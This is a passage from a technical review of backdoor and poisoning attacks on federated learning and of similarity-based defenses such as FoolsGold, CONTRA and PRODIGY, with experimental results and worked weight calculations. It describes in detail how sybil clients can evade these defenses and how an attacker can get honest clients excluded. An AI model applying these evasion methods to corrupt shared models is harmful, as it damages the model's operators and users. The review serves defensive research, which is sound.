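Cerberus Poisoning, or CerP, tries to make the attackers' models differ by adding that aim to their training. Lyu, Han and colleagues, in *Poisoning with Cerberus* (2023), let the attackers share one trigger and exchange their models in every round. The attackers jointly minimize

$$\sum_i \Big(L_i^{\text{clean}} + L_i^{\text{trigger}} + \alpha\,\lVert h_i - h_i^{\text{clean}}\rVert\Big) + \beta \sum_{i,j} \cos(h_i, h_j)$$

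$h_i$ is attacker $i$'s model. The first two terms measure its errors on clean examples and on examples with the trigger. The third keeps the model close to $h_i^{\text{clean}}$, the one the attacker would have trained honestly, and the last penalizes similarity between the attackers' models.

The attackers also adjust the trigger, within a set distance of the original. They look for a version that the current model already tends to classify as they want, so that their updates have to change the model less.

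Lyu and colleagues compared CerP with DBA and with an attack in which every sybil trains on the same trigger. They allowed at most four attackers per round. The table shows the attack success rates under FoolsGold on loan records and on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes.

| Attack | CIFAR-100 | Loans |
|---|---|---|
| Same trigger | 72.73% | 0% |
| DBA | 0.44% | 0.85% |
| CerP | 91.48% | 99.97% |

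CerP evaded FoolsGold, but its similarity penalty contributed little. When Lyu and colleagues removed the penalty by setting $\beta$ to zero, the attack's success rate on the loan dataset fell only from 99.97% to 99.96%. When they used the original trigger without adjusting it, the rate fell to zero. On a third dataset, of clothing images, the attack succeeded more than 99% of the time with either the penalty or the trigger adjustment removed.

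The penalty is probably so weak because its formula compares whole models, while FoolsGold compares updates, and all the attackers' models start from the same shared model. Suppose each update is a tenth as long as that model and perpendicular to it. Two identical updates then give models with a cosine of 1, and two perpendicular updates give models with a cosine of 0.99. Lyu and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.0001, so changing the updates from identical to perpendicular would lower the total by only about 0.000001 per pair.

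The adjusted trigger probably works by leaving less poison in each update. Only five of the 64 examples in an attacker's batch carried the trigger. If the model hardly has to change to learn those five, the update mostly reflects the attacker's ordinary data, which are non-IID like everyone else's. The attackers' updates would then differ from one another for the same reason honest clients' updates do.

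The result for DBA on CIFAR-100 is harder to explain. Lyu and colleagues write that dividing the trigger helps to defeat FoolsGold, but in their table FoolsGold stopped DBA and let through the sybils with identical triggers. DBA reached more than 73% against two defenses that rely on added noise, so the model could learn the pieces. The paper doesn't give the attackers' weights, which might show what happened.

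### More pieces or more attackers?

DBA differs from a single attacker by both splitting the trigger and adding attackers. Lian, Zeng and Wang set out to separate these two changes in *SoK*, a November 2026 review of distributed backdoors. None of the 19 attack studies they examined compared a split trigger with the same attackers using the whole trigger. They then ran that comparison themselves as part of a set of 875 training runs.

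The experiments used 100 clients with non-IID data, and the server picked ten of them at random in each round. The table shows attack success rates on CIFAR-10 with plain averaging, for one type of network. The second column gives the rate after the attackers had left and honest clients had trained for another 100 rounds.

| Attackers | End of attack | 100 rounds later |
|---|---|---|
| One, whole trigger | 51.5% | 17.2% |
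| Four, whole trigger | 87.0% | 53.2% |
| Four, one piece each | 86.4% | 43.6% |

In these experiments, the whole gain came from adding attackers, and splitting the trigger made the backdoor fade faster. Across all settings, adding attackers raised the success rate by 7.5 to 83.4 points on average. Splitting the trigger changed it by between -16.5 and +18.5 points when attackers had the same opportunity to tune training for split and unsplit triggers.

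Splitting the trigger helped when its pieces were far apart. Xie and colleagues had placed the bars within a few pixels of each other. When Lian and colleagues moved them to the four corners of the image, the split trigger outperformed the whole one by 7.1 points at the end of the attack and by 16.6 points 100 rounds later.

They also repeated a version of DBA in which each attacker sends one greatly enlarged update. The split attack again outlasted a single attacker that sent one such update, but a single attacker that sent four came within 6.1 points of four attackers with the whole trigger. Xie and colleagues had seen hints of this in 2020, when a single attacker in one of their extra tests did better than DBA on both photo datasets. That attacker injected the whole trigger as many times as the group injected pieces, with fewer poisoned examples each time.

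This weakens the comparison between 91.55% and 2.91% on MNIST, since the divided attack had four times as many attackers. It also weakens Xu and colleagues' comparison of two or three attackers with one. Their finding that FoolsGold barely affected the divided attack is safer, because it compares the same attackers with and without the defense. The objection also applies less to Lyu and colleagues' table, because all its attacks had the same limit on attackers. The table therefore seems to contain the missing comparison, though they didn't present it as one.

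Lian and colleagues tested whole and split triggers against Multi-Krum and two other filters, one that clusters updates and one that compares them with an update from the server's own clean data. On CIFAR-10, with these filters in place, the success rate was 9% to 28% for the whole trigger and 3% to 9% for the split trigger. Splitting should help against filters that penalize clients for resembling each other, but none of these three does that. FoolsGold does, but Lian and colleagues did not run it, so their results don't show whether splitting hides sybils from it.

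Lian and colleagues list three attacks from 2025 that build on DBA. Their designers tested them against FoolsGold but didn't run the same attackers with the whole trigger for comparison.

### What each disguise costs

FoolsGold's convergence proof assumes that sybils with one goal all push towards the same vector. But a goal determines only what the finished model should do. The server adds the updates together, and many different sets of updates have the same sum.

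Each sybil has less effect when the attacker uses different updates. Suppose each sybil sends an update of length 1 that affects only the trigger's pixels in the one-layer classifier. A sybil that trains on one bar raises the score for class 2 by one point. A sybil that trains on the whole trigger puts 1/2 on each of the four bars, because $4 \times (1/2)^2 = 1$, and raises the score by two points when all four bars appear. The last column assumes that FoolsGold works ideally, giving no weight to identical updates and full weight to updates at right angles.

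| Attackers | Points with plain averaging | Points with FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|
| One, whole trigger | 2 | 2 |
| Four, whole trigger | 8 | 0 |
| Four, one piece each | 4 | 4 |

In this model, splitting the trigger halves the four attackers' combined strength, but they are still twice as strong as one attacker, and splitting lets them evade FoolsGold. Real sybils also share a label, so their updates would not be at right angles, and FoolsGold could reduce their weights somewhat, as it did on the photographs in 2020. The CIFAR-100 result from Lyu and colleagues directly contradicts the last column, so it would be worth testing all three rows under FoolsGold and publishing the weights.

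*Unveiling Hidden Threats* (2025) notes that splitting an attack among clients dilutes it, and that adding poisoned examples to compensate can make the combined update stand out. In Lian and colleagues' runs with a small image network on MNIST, the split trigger reached only 36% when attackers made two passes through their data per round, compared with 92% for the whole trigger. With six passes, the split trigger did about as well as the whole one.

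A piece of the attack can also be lost if the server rarely picks the client that carries it. Attackers can guard against this by giving clients overlapping pieces. On CIFAR-10, overlapping pieces kept the success rate 10 to 14 points higher than separate ones after 100 honest rounds. However, more overlap should also make the clients' updates more similar, which would make them easier for FoolsGold to detect.

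CerP needs much closer coordination than DBA, because its attackers exchange models and adjust the trigger in every round, while DBA's only have to agree on their pieces of the trigger once. Such coordination is easy for one person running many fake clients on one computer, but harder for separate organizations working together. Sybils with separate targets need no coordination, but only one client then supports each backdoor, and that client's share of the average shrinks as more honest clients join.

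## What do honest clients with similar data lose?

FoolsGold penalizes similar updates regardless of why they are similar. Two clinics in the same town may send updates as similar as those of two sybils, and both can then lose all influence on the model. Whether this happens depends more on how the two clinics compare with the other clients than on how similar they are to each other.

### One close pair

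Take three honest clients and no attacker. A and B hold nearly the same kind of data, and their update histories have a cosine of 0.90. C's data are different, and its history has a cosine of 0.10 with each of theirs. With $\kappa = 1$, FoolsGold gives these weights:

| Client | Highest similarity after pardoning | 1 minus that | Rescaled | Final weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
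| B | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| C | 0.01 | 0.99 | 1 | 1 |

The model now trains on C's data alone. If A and B hold all the images of the digit 4, the model never learns to recognize a 4. FoolsGold drops both clients, although keeping one or giving each half weight would be enough to avoid counting the same evidence twice.

Without C, A and B would both get full weight, because their provisional weights of 0.10 would be the largest and rescaling would raise them to 1. With C present, A and B get some weight only if C's cosine similarity with both of them is above 0.81, and full weight only if it is above about 0.87.

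Being numerous doesn't protect honest clients either. If a hundred of them all had a cosine of 0.90 with one another, a single client like C would reduce all hundred of their weights to zero. C might be a hospital with unusual patients, or it might be a lone attacker, who would then control the model.

### Small differences, large penalties

Clients can also lose most of their weight when no client's update differs much from the others. Suppose there are four honest clients, and one pair has a cosine similarity of 0.95 while every other pair has 0.87. The two clients in the closest pair each get a provisional weight of 0.05, and the other two get 0.13. Rescaling turns these into 0.38 and 1, and the logit then reduces 0.38 to 0.03, so the closest pair are left with 3% weight each while the other two have full weight.

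In this example the penalty rises steeply with the pair's similarity:

| Cosine within the pair | Weight of each client in the pair |
|---|---|
| 0.87 | 100% |
| 0.90 | 100% |
| 0.92 | 97% |
| 0.93 | 65% |
| 0.94 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 3% |
| 0.96 | 0% |

The harm to honest clients comes from uneven similarity. If all four clients were equally similar, none would lose anything, even at a cosine of 0.99. Because rescaling works with ratios, the same gap in similarity matters more when all the clients are similar. If all the other pairs have a cosine of 0.50, a pair loses everything when it reaches 0.81, a gap of 0.31. If the others are at 0.97, it loses everything at 0.989, a gap of only 0.019.

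Honest clients can differ in this way even when their data are IID. Suppose two clients use training batches five times as large as everyone else's, so their updates have a fifth of the noise variance. After some rounds, the squared length of the noise is 2% of the signal's in their histories and 10% in the other clients' histories. The cosine similarity is then 0.98 between the two, 0.94 between either of them and another client, and 0.91 between any two of the others. Pardoning lowers the other clients' similarity score from 0.94 to 0.91, so their provisional weight is 0.09. The two clients with large batches have a provisional weight of 0.02, which rescales to 0.22 and ends at zero, so the clients with the most reliable updates lose all their influence.

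More rounds of training don't help these clients. The noise in every client's history shrinks by the same factor, so the ratio between the provisional weights stays close to one fifth. This calculation assumes a constant signal, which real training doesn't have. Still, it shows that a client can be penalized for how it trains as well as for what data it holds.

### When pardoning gives no relief

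Pardoning can't help A and B, or the pair at 0.95, because the two clients in each pair have equal suspicion scores. It helps a client only when its match resembles a third client even more, as happens when the match is one of several sybils.

This gives an attacker a way to exclude a chosen client's updates. Suppose two sybils have a cosine similarity of 0.99 with each other and 0.90 with the victim, and all other pairs of clients have a similarity of 0.10. Pardoning lowers the victim's similarity from 0.90 to 0.82, which gives it a provisional weight of 0.18. The unrelated clients have provisional weights of 0.90, so the victim's weight is rescaled to 0.20, and its final weight is zero.

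A single imitator can get an honest client excluded more easily than two can. The imitator and the victim have the same maximum similarity, so pardoning does nothing, and a cosine of 0.66 between them is enough to exclude both. The attacker gives up one account's influence to remove the honest client. If two imitators have a cosine of 0.99 with each other, each needs a cosine of 0.81 with the victim to exclude it.

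In the digit experiment, an attacker could get an honest client removed without mislabelling anything. One account trains on correctly labelled 1s, which makes its updates resemble those of the only honest client with 1s, and FoolsGold removes both. A second account could then label 1s as 7s with no honest updates on 1s to counteract it. Something close to the first step happened by accident in Fung and colleagues' own backdoor test, where a lone attacker labelled everything as a 7 and FoolsGold apparently removed both the attacker and the honest client with the 7s.

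FoolsGold also wrongly penalized an honest client on KDDCup99, a network traffic dataset, and Fung and colleagues found that the model then misclassified more of that client's traffic. Each honest client held one type of traffic, and the types ranged from as few as five examples to more than 280,000. Losing a client with one of the large classes would noticeably lower overall accuracy, but losing a client with five of the 494,020 examples would barely change it.

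Researchers have studied deliberate imitation mainly as an attack on rules that estimate the middle of the updates. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (2020) introduced an attack called Mimic, in which all malicious clients copy one honest client's update. The copies pull the result towards that client and away from the rest. No filter can recognize the copies by their content, because they are identical to an honest update. The attack did harm only with non-IID data, since copying one of many nearly identical clients changes little.

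*A Weighted Loss Approach to Robust Federated Learning under Data Heterogeneity* (2025) found that mimic was often the most damaging of five attacks in tests with the median, the trimmed mean, Multi-Krum and the geometric median. The version of mimic it tested copies an honest outlier that has other honest updates around it, which makes the copies harder to detect.

Copying a client would reduce its influence under FoolsGold, so an attacker would copy the client it wants to remove. Under the median, the copied client gains influence, so the attacker instead copies one whose data it wants to favor.

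*SoK: Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks and Defenses in Federated Learning* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) includes both Mimic and FoolsGold in a large benchmark. Its main results average over attacks or over defenses, so they don't show how FoolsGold did against Mimic. No published test appears to measure how often imitation gets an honest client excluded.

Exact copying also requires the attacker to see the victim's updates, and Fung and colleagues assume it can't. Without that access, the attacker has to train on similar data and hope its updates come close enough to the victim's. That should be easy if the victim's data is images of a single digit and hard if it is one person's messages.

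### A hundred clients

*CONTRA* (Awan, Luo and Li, 2021) reports the most detailed measurements of FoolsGold's accuracy with varied client data, using FoolsGold as the baseline for a new similarity-based defense. Awan and colleagues objected that Fung and colleagues had tested few clients, had included all of them in every round, and had split the data artificially.

Their own tests used 100 clients for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 50 clients, one for each US state, for a set of loan records. The server picked a tenth of the clients in each round. They divided the images among clients using Dirichlet parameters from 0.05 to 1,000. At 0.05, most clients hold little besides one or two classes, and at 1,000 the data are practically IID. Between 5% and 50% of the clients flipped labels.

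FoolsGold stopped most of the attacks, with an average attack success rate of 3.2%. But the models trained with it averaged 76.3% accuracy, 9.9 points below models trained without an attack. Awan and colleagues attribute the loss to FoolsGold penalizing honest clients by mistake.

The clients' weights weren't published and FoolsGold wasn't run without an attack, so the 9.9-point loss includes the effects of both the attack and the defense. The attack success rates suggest that the attackers' direct effect was small. With 5% attackers and nearly IID digit data, FoolsGold's accuracy was 83.7%, compared with 90% for the unattacked model. The attackers got 2.1% of one digit's images misclassified as they intended, which accounts for about 0.2 points of the 6.3-point difference. CONTRA reached 88.0% in the same setting, so much of the loss was avoidable.

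Similar data does not seem to be the whole problem, because FoolsGold did not do worst with IID data. The next table shows its accuracy on the digits, averaged over the five proportions of attackers.

| Dirichlet parameter | FoolsGold | CONTRA | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 69.5% | 73.3% | 3.8 |
| 1 | 78.2% | 82.4% | 4.1 |
| 10 | 80.1% | 85.2% | 5.1 |
| 100 | 79.9% | 84.9% | 5.0 |
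| 1,000 | 79.4% | 84.8% | 5.4 |

FoolsGold did worst where the clients' data differed most. Very different data make training harder under any rule, and CONTRA also did badly there. The gap between the two defenses grows with similarity, which fits Awan and colleagues' explanation, but it grows only from 3.8 to 5.4 points. CONTRA also penalizes similar clients, so the gap is probably smaller than the loss that FoolsGold's penalties cause.

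Similarity-based detection can wrongly penalize honest clients even when data vary widely between clients. With a hundred clients and ten digits, many clients share a main digit even at a Dirichlet parameter of 0.05, and each of them can have a close match. Fung and colleagues avoided this in their basic setup by giving each digit to only one honest client.

Part of the loss may come from how Awan and colleagues trained the model. When they repeated Fung and colleagues' test with ten clients holding one digit each and five sybils, they got 81.9% accuracy, compared with the 91% Fung and colleagues had reported. Awan and colleagues trained for 100 rounds on the digits, and Fung and colleagues for 3,000. In the same series of tests by Awan and colleagues, FoolsGold reached 87.8% when every client held an even sample of all the digits, but 79.5% with a Dirichlet parameter of 1,000. That parameter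 also divides the data almost evenly, so something else must have differed between the two runs.

Honest clients may also be penalized more often when more clients take part in each round. Awan and colleagues tested CONTRA with nearly IID data and a third of the clients malicious. Accuracy was 83.2% with ten clients per round, 76.9% with twenty and 78.5% with forty. They think CONTRA penalized more honest clients when the group was larger. The same should apply to FoolsGold, because a client's closest match can only get closer as the server compares it with more clients. With CONTRA, however, the effect largely disappeared when clients made five passes through their data per round instead of one. Accuracy was then 86.7%, 89.0% and 87.9%.

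### Similar clients lose most when someone else attacks

In the constructed cases, honest clients with similar data are safe until a client unlike them joins. Several experiments show the same pattern, although none comes with enough published weights to prove the cause.

In *Defending against the Label-flipping Attack in Federated Learning* (2022), Jebreel, Domingo-Ferrer and colleagues criticized FoolsGold and CONTRA for penalizing honest clients with similar updates. They tested FoolsGold against attackers making up as much as half of the clients. On MNIST, with IID data spread over 100 clients, it was the worst defense they tried. The attack success rate under FoolsGold was close to 100% with any attackers present, while the median, the trimmed mean and Multi-Krum all coped with up to 40% attackers.

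Their stability figures show how sudden this was. For each defense, they measured accuracy on 7s, the digit under attack, over all rounds and divided its standard deviation by its mean. Without an attack, the ratio was 0.31 for FoolsGold and 0.11 for the other rules, so FoolsGold was less steady, but the model still learned to recognize 7s. With 10% attackers, FoolsGold's ratio rose to 7.31. Because accuracy must lie between 0 and 1, a ratio of $c$ means that the average is at most $1/(1+c^2)$. The model therefore recognized fewer than 2% of the 7s on average during training.

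Jebreel and colleagues explain that MNIST digits vary little, so honest clients with IID data send nearly the same update. But IID data don't necessarily make clients' updates too similar. FoolsGold worked well with IID data on CIFAR-10, where photographs of the same thing can look very different, and on movie reviews, where two honest clients seldom have similarly worded text. On CIFAR-10, it did worse when the data were mildly non-IID, because clients held different classes and those differences hid the attackers' similarity.

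Zhang and colleagues found a much larger loss on MNIST. They tested each defense against seven attacks that use poisoned training data, including label flipping and several backdoors, and reported the average accuracy. The non-IID tests used a Dirichlet parameter of 0.5.

| Clients' training per round | Data | Plain averaging | FoolsGold |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | IID | 95.2% | 69.6% |
| One step | Non-IID | 94.7% | 62.4% |
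| Several steps | IID | 85.0% | 42.6% |
| Several steps | Non-IID | 83.6% | 24.8% |

Across the four settings, FoolsGold's accuracy averaged 49.9%, compared with 89.6% for plain averaging. It lowered the average attack success rate from 76.7% to 47.9%. Plain averaging's accuracy shows that most of these attacks leave the rest of the model working, so the number of attackers alone can't explain FoolsGold's lower accuracy. Either FoolsGold removed honest clients or it gave the attackers far more weight than averaging did, and removing honest clients would itself give the attackers more weight.

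In the benchmark's IID setting with several steps per round, models that weren't attacked had an accuracy of 98.5%, averaged over the defenses. If that average includes FoolsGold, its accuracy without an attack must have been at least 73%, because no other defense can exceed 100%. Under attack, its accuracy was 42.6%, so similar data alone don't explain that low accuracy.

Zhang and colleagues blame settings that don't adapt to the data. Their CIFAR-10 runs of FoolsGold against attacks on the updates themselves also ended in errors, so other implementations may do better. The non-IID results still weaken the view that FoolsGold suits clients with different data. A Dirichlet parameter of 0.5 makes clients different overall but can leave some pairs much more similar than others, and this uneven similarity triggers the penalty.

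The hospital study is the best evidence that similar clients can be safe. With no attack, Tertulino and colleagues measured an AUC of 0.889 for FoolsGold and 0.874 for plain averaging after 50 rounds. The difference is smaller than the variation between runs, but there is no sign that FoolsGold lowered the AUC. Presumably the hospitals were about equally similar, so rescaling protected them until the noisy sybils joined.

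### Who bears the cost

Jimenez-Gutierrez and colleagues write in a survey that FoolsGold makes aggregation fairer by giving less weight to overrepresented updates, but that it may also discard important local models and fail to train at all. If ten clients hold near-copies of the same data, plain averaging counts that data ten times, and it seems reasonable to count it once. FoolsGold can reduce the count to zero, in which case the model doesn't learn from the data most clients share.

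The median and similar rules tend to disadvantage clients with unusual data. *FedSECA* describes how the Mimic attack makes this worse, because the copied updates form a false majority and exclude the most informative clients' updates from the result.

Jebreel and colleagues' stability figures show both kinds of harm, even without attackers. The researchers also divided MNIST so that each of the 100 clients held images of only one digit, with ten clients holding the 7s.

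| Rule | Variation in accuracy on 7s, IID | Variation in accuracy on 7s, one digit per client |
|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Median | 0.11 | 2.50 |
| FoolsGold | 0.31 | 0.38 |

A ratio of 2.50 means that the median's average accuracy on 7s was below 14%. The ninety clients without 7s outvoted the ten that had them. FoolsGold did much better than the median here but worse with IID data. An operator who chooses between the two is therefore also choosing which honest clients are more likely to lose influence over the model.

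FoolsGold also shifts influence from large clients to small ones, because it ignores how much data each client has. In one division of the hospital data, the largest hospital had 19% of the admissions and the smallest had 1.6%. If both keep full weight under FoolsGold, they count equally. This helps the small hospital, but gives each patient in the large one about a twelfth of the influence of a patient in the small one.

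A client with weight 0 has no influence on the shared model but still receives it, and the model may work well for that client if others with similar data keep their weight. Clients lose the most when FoolsGold excludes their whole group. To find such groups, researchers would have to run the defense without an attack, record every client's weight and test the model on each client's own data.

Tertulino and colleagues compared a shared model, trained by federated averaging with no attackers, with models that each hospital trained alone. The shared model had a higher AUC on a hospital's own patients in 33 of 50 cases. In one division of the data, three hospitals with death rates below 1% gained 0.05 to 0.08 in AUC, while two with rates near 10% gained almost nothing. Hospitals with few deaths would therefore lose the most if a defense removed the others they learn from. The study reports FoolsGold's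 AUC only for all the hospitals' test patients together, so it doesn't show whether FoolsGold left any one hospital worse off.

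## How have later defenses changed the similarity test?

FoolsGold can give two honest clients zero weight because their updates are more alike than those of other clients, while sybils can escape detection by varying their updates. Later designs change how many similar clients it takes to penalize a client, the similarity threshold, or whether similarity alone is enough to exclude a client. Several of these designs handle identical sybils well and penalize fewer honest clients, but few of the tests used sybils that vary their updates to evade the new rule.

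### Averaging several matches

CONTRA, the defense that Awan and colleagues compared with FoolsGold in their tests with a hundred clients, keeps most of FoolsGold's steps. But it scores a client by the average of its $k$ highest similarities instead of by the highest one:

$$\tau_j = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{p\,\in\,\text{top } k} \cos(H_j, H_p)$$

The server then turns this score into a weight as FoolsGold does.

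In the earlier example, two honest clients, A and B, have a cosine similarity of 0.90 with each other and 0.10 with a third client, C. FoolsGold gives A and B no weight. With $k = 2$, A's score is the average of 0.90 and 0.10, which is 0.50, while C's is 0.10. Ignoring pardoning, A and B each get a weight of 0.72.

Averaging protects small groups of sybils in the same way. Suppose $k = 5$ and two sybils have a cosine of 0.95 with each other, while all other pairs of clients are at 0.10. Each sybil's top five matches average only 0.27, so it keeps full weight. A group needs at least $k+1$ members before all of a sybil's top matches are other sybils. Awan and colleagues suggest setting $k$ from an estimate of the number of attackers, which FoolsGold doesn't require.

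CONTRA also keeps a reputation score for each client. When a client takes part in a round of image training, the server lowers its score by 0.1 if $\tau_j$ is above a preset threshold, and otherwise raises it by 0.1. The reputation $r_j$, rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, sets the client's chance of selection:

$$p_j = C + C(1-C)\,r_j$$

Here $C$ is the share of clients that take part in each round. With $C = 0.1$, a client's chance of being picked ranges from 10% to 19%, so the server would still pick a sybil with the worst reputation about half as often as a client with the best.

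The published algorithm, however, has the server select the clients with the highest $p_j$ instead of drawing at random. Read literally, this rule lets the first clients that pass the test keep the top scores and stay selected for the rest of training, so the server may never use the other clients' data.

CONTRA's models averaged 80.8% accuracy and a 0.9% attack success rate over three datasets. They lost 5.5 points of accuracy compared with models trained without an attack, a little over half of what FoolsGold lost. The attack success rate never exceeded 2.3%, even when half of the clients flipped labels. When a third of the clients were malicious and the data was nearly IID, a backdoor attack succeeded on 2.9% of the targeted digits under CONTRA, compared with 18% under FoolsGold. Awan and colleagues did not test the averaging and the reputation scores separately, so either could account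 for the improvement.

A lone attacker is still a problem. With one attacker instead of twenty, the attack success rate rose from 1.9% to 8.4%, and accuracy fell from 85.2% to 81.2%. Adding Multi-Krum lowered the attack success rate to 2.7% and raised accuracy to 84.9%.

Awan and colleagues also acknowledge that pairs of sybils could defeat CONTRA by adding noise that cancels out. They mention Fung and colleagues' filter for important parameters as a remedy, but leave it for future work.

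### A fixed limit

CONTRA still evaluates clients relative to one another. *A Four-Pronged Defense Against Byzantine Attacks in Federated Learning* (Wan, Lu and colleagues, 2023) instead sets a fixed limit, and the server rejects any client whose update has a cosine similarity above 0.8 with even one other update in the same round.

This changes which honest clients are at risk.

| Honest clients | FoolsGold | Fixed limit of 0.8 |
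|---|---|---|
| One pair at 0.79, all other pairs at 0.10 | Excludes the pair | Keeps everyone |
| Ten clients, all pairs at 0.90 | Keeps everyone | Excludes everyone |

A fixed limit protects a fairly similar pair of clients when a client unlike them joins, but it doesn't protect them when all the clients are very similar. Wan and colleagues argue that honest updates never come that close to each other, even with IID data.

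Whether they are right depends on how noisy the updates are. By the earlier formula, two honest clients with IID data have an expected cosine above 0.8 in a single round when the noise's squared length is less than a quarter of the signal's. More training data makes an update less noisy. Wan and colleagues' clients had 10 to 500 images each in two tests and 1,000 to 1,500 in the third, which used CIFAR-10. There, with IID data and 30% attackers, accuracy with the filter was 75.2%, compared with 76.9% without attack or defense, so the filter can't have removed many useful updates. A hospital with 100,000 records could send much less noisy updates, so the limit might need to be higher there.

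An attacker can easily keep sybils under the fixed limit. If each sybil adds independent noise just over half as long as the common update, the cosine between any two falls below 0.8. The noisy sybils that took over the hospital model in Tertulino and colleagues' test had an expected cosine of 0.50, so they would have passed this filter.

An attacker can also pass the test without weakening the attack much. By the earlier calculation, sybils with a cosine similarity of 0.8 whose noise cancels out keep about 90% of the strength of identical copies.

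The similarity filter is one of the defense's four parts. Before each round, the server favors clients whose updates it has usually accepted. It judges each client by the worse of its whole record and its last ten selections, so a sybil can't rely on early good behavior. After the similarity filter, a second filter looks for outliers. It averages each client's updates over time, scales the results to equal length and splits the clients into two groups by how far they lie from the center along the main direction of variation. It drops the outer group unless the two groups point in similar directions. Finally, a small neural network trained on previously accepted updates smooths updates that look slightly distorted.

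Wan and colleagues tested this with 50 clients, 15 of them malicious, against four attacks. In two, the attackers collude. ALIE shifts the honest clients' average by a small multiple of their spread, and Fall of Empires reverses that average. In the third attack, each attacker trains with wrong labels, and in the fourth, each reverses its own update. On CIFAR-10 with non-IID data, the full defense kept accuracy above 73% in all four cases, compared with a baseline of 75.5%. When 48% of clients were attackers using ALIE, it reached 71.6%, while the best of five other defenses reached 46.4%.

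Removing the similarity filter lowered accuracy by 4.9 points under ALIE, 2.3 under Fall of Empires and less than half a point under the other two attacks. The remaining parts therefore provided most of the protection. One of them, the outlier filter, assumes that most clients are honest, and Wan and colleagues say the defense gets worse when attackers dominate. They did not measure attack success rates or compare the method with FoolsGold.

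### Scoring closeness and sameness together

Krum trusts updates that agree, while FoolsGold suspects them. Ergisi, Maßny and Bitar (2025), in *PRODIGY*, combine both judgments in one score. The server must know the number of attackers, $f$, which must be less than half of the $N$ clients. For each client $k$, it sorts the squared distances to all the other updates from smallest, $\delta_{k,1}$, to largest, $\delta_{k,N-1}$. The proximity score is

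$$s_p(k) = \frac{1}{\sum_{i=f}^{N-f-1} \delta_{k,i}}$$

The score is high for a client whose update lies near many others. The sum leaves out the $f-1$ nearest neighbors, so colluding clients can't raise their scores by sending copies. It also leaves out the $f$ farthest, so attackers can't lower an honest client's score by sending an extreme update.

For the dissimilarity score, the server takes the client and its $f-1$ nearest neighbors and divides the spread of their updates, $\sigma$, by the length of their average, $\mu$:

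$$s_d(k) = \frac{\sigma}{\lVert \mu \rVert}$$

If the group consists of identical updates, its spread is zero and so is the score. The server multiplies the two scores, sets the $f$ lowest products to zero and uses the rest as weights in an average.

An example shows when this settles the conflict. Seven honest clients and three attackers all send updates of length 1, and the attackers' updates are at right angles to the honest ones. The table gives the product of the two scores.

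| Cosine between honest clients | Honest client | Identical attackers | Attackers at cosine 0.5 | Attackers at cosine 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.33 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |
| 0.1 | 0.17 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.15 |

When honest clients are similar, attackers who vary their updates avoid the penalty for sameness but are still far from the honest majority, so they score less than half as much as honest clients. This improves on FoolsGold, which would favor the varied attackers here. When honest clients have little in common, proximity hardly separates them from attackers. Varied attackers score 0.15 and honest clients 0.17, a difference that ordinary noise could easily reverse.

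Ergisi and colleagues' results follow this pattern. They trained on CIFAR-10 with ten clients, three of them malicious, using either IID data or strongly non-IID data (Dirichlet parameter 0.1). They compared against five established rules, each strengthened by first averaging every update with its nearest neighbors. The table shows accuracy with ten local training steps per round and no momentum.

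| Attack | IID: PRODIGY | IID: best other rule | Non-IID: PRODIGY | Non-IID: best other rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 86.1% | 74.7% | 77.1% |
| ALIE | 85.0% | 57.8% | 66.1% | 23.7% |
| Fall of Empires, weak | 84.3% | 82.1% | 68.3% | 59.9% |
| Fall of Empires, strong | 84.4% | 85.0% | 68.1% | 69.5% |
| Label flipping | 84.8% | 85.2% | 62.7% | 61.8% |
| Sign flipping | 83.4% | 84.2% | 61.5% | 69.4% |

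PRODIGY's large gains are against ALIE and the weak version of Fall of Empires, two attacks in which every attacker sends exactly the same vector. The dissimilarity score therefore drops to zero, which makes the attackers easy to detect. A search for duplicates would find them too. In label flipping and sign flipping, each attacker starts from its own data, so their updates differ, and PRODIGY does about as well as the other rules or worse.

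PRODIGY was weakest against sign flipping, in which each attacker reverses its own honest update. With momentum and non-IID data, its accuracy under this attack fell to 46.7%, while plain averaging reached 64.0%. Neither the closeness nor the sameness of updates identified the attackers when the data was non-IID. Ergisi and colleagues measured distances in one round and found a malicious client that was closer to an honest client than another honest client was.

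The two scores therefore resolve the conflict for exact copies, and probably for varied sybils when honest clients broadly agree, but not for varied attackers among very different honest clients. Ergisi and colleagues left it to future work to study attacks designed to evade both scores and to find a way to estimate $f$.

### Judging groups instead of pairs

Two designs from 2026 look for groups of similar clients. *STAR-FL* (Tabassum and Wu, 2026) reduces each client's last-layer update to two numbers, splits the clients into two clusters and flags the cluster whose members have the higher average cosine similarity.

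This rule always labels a cluster suspicious, even when nobody is attacking. A second test compares each client's update with a running average of its own past updates and flags the smaller group of clients, on the assumption that attackers are a minority and behave less consistently. It is meant to catch attackers who poison only in some rounds, a tactic that helped sybils evade FoolsGold.

Tabassum and Wu write that the server next removes clients that both tests flag, but their algorithm removes any client that either test flags, which would exclude more honest clients.

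In the last step, the server counts how many of the remaining clients' updates would raise each parameter and how many would lower it. If the two counts differ by at most 3 or 4, depending on the setting, the server reverses the update for that parameter.

The tests used 20 clients, half of which took part in each round, and a backdoor triggered by a small plus sign. The next table shows the attack success rates when 30% of the clients were malicious. RLR is an older defense that uses only the parameter-by-parameter vote.

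| Defense | Clothing images | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain averaging | 100% | 77.5% | 52% |
| FoolsGold | 39.5% | 71.3% | 43% |
| RLR | 48.6% | 43.6% | 21% |
| STAR-FL | 3.6% | 4.1% | 7% |

STAR-FL's accuracy was 2 to 4 points lower than FoolsGold's. The gap between RLR and STAR-FL suggests that filtering clients makes a large difference with this many attackers.

The tests of single parts provide less evidence about similarity. They used only two malicious clients (10%), and the vote alone did about as well as the full defense. The similarity test alone held the attack to 2.0% on the clothing images and 4.6% on CIFAR-10. But with half the clients drawn at random each round, both attackers take part in only about 24% of rounds, so most rounds had no pair of attackers to compare.

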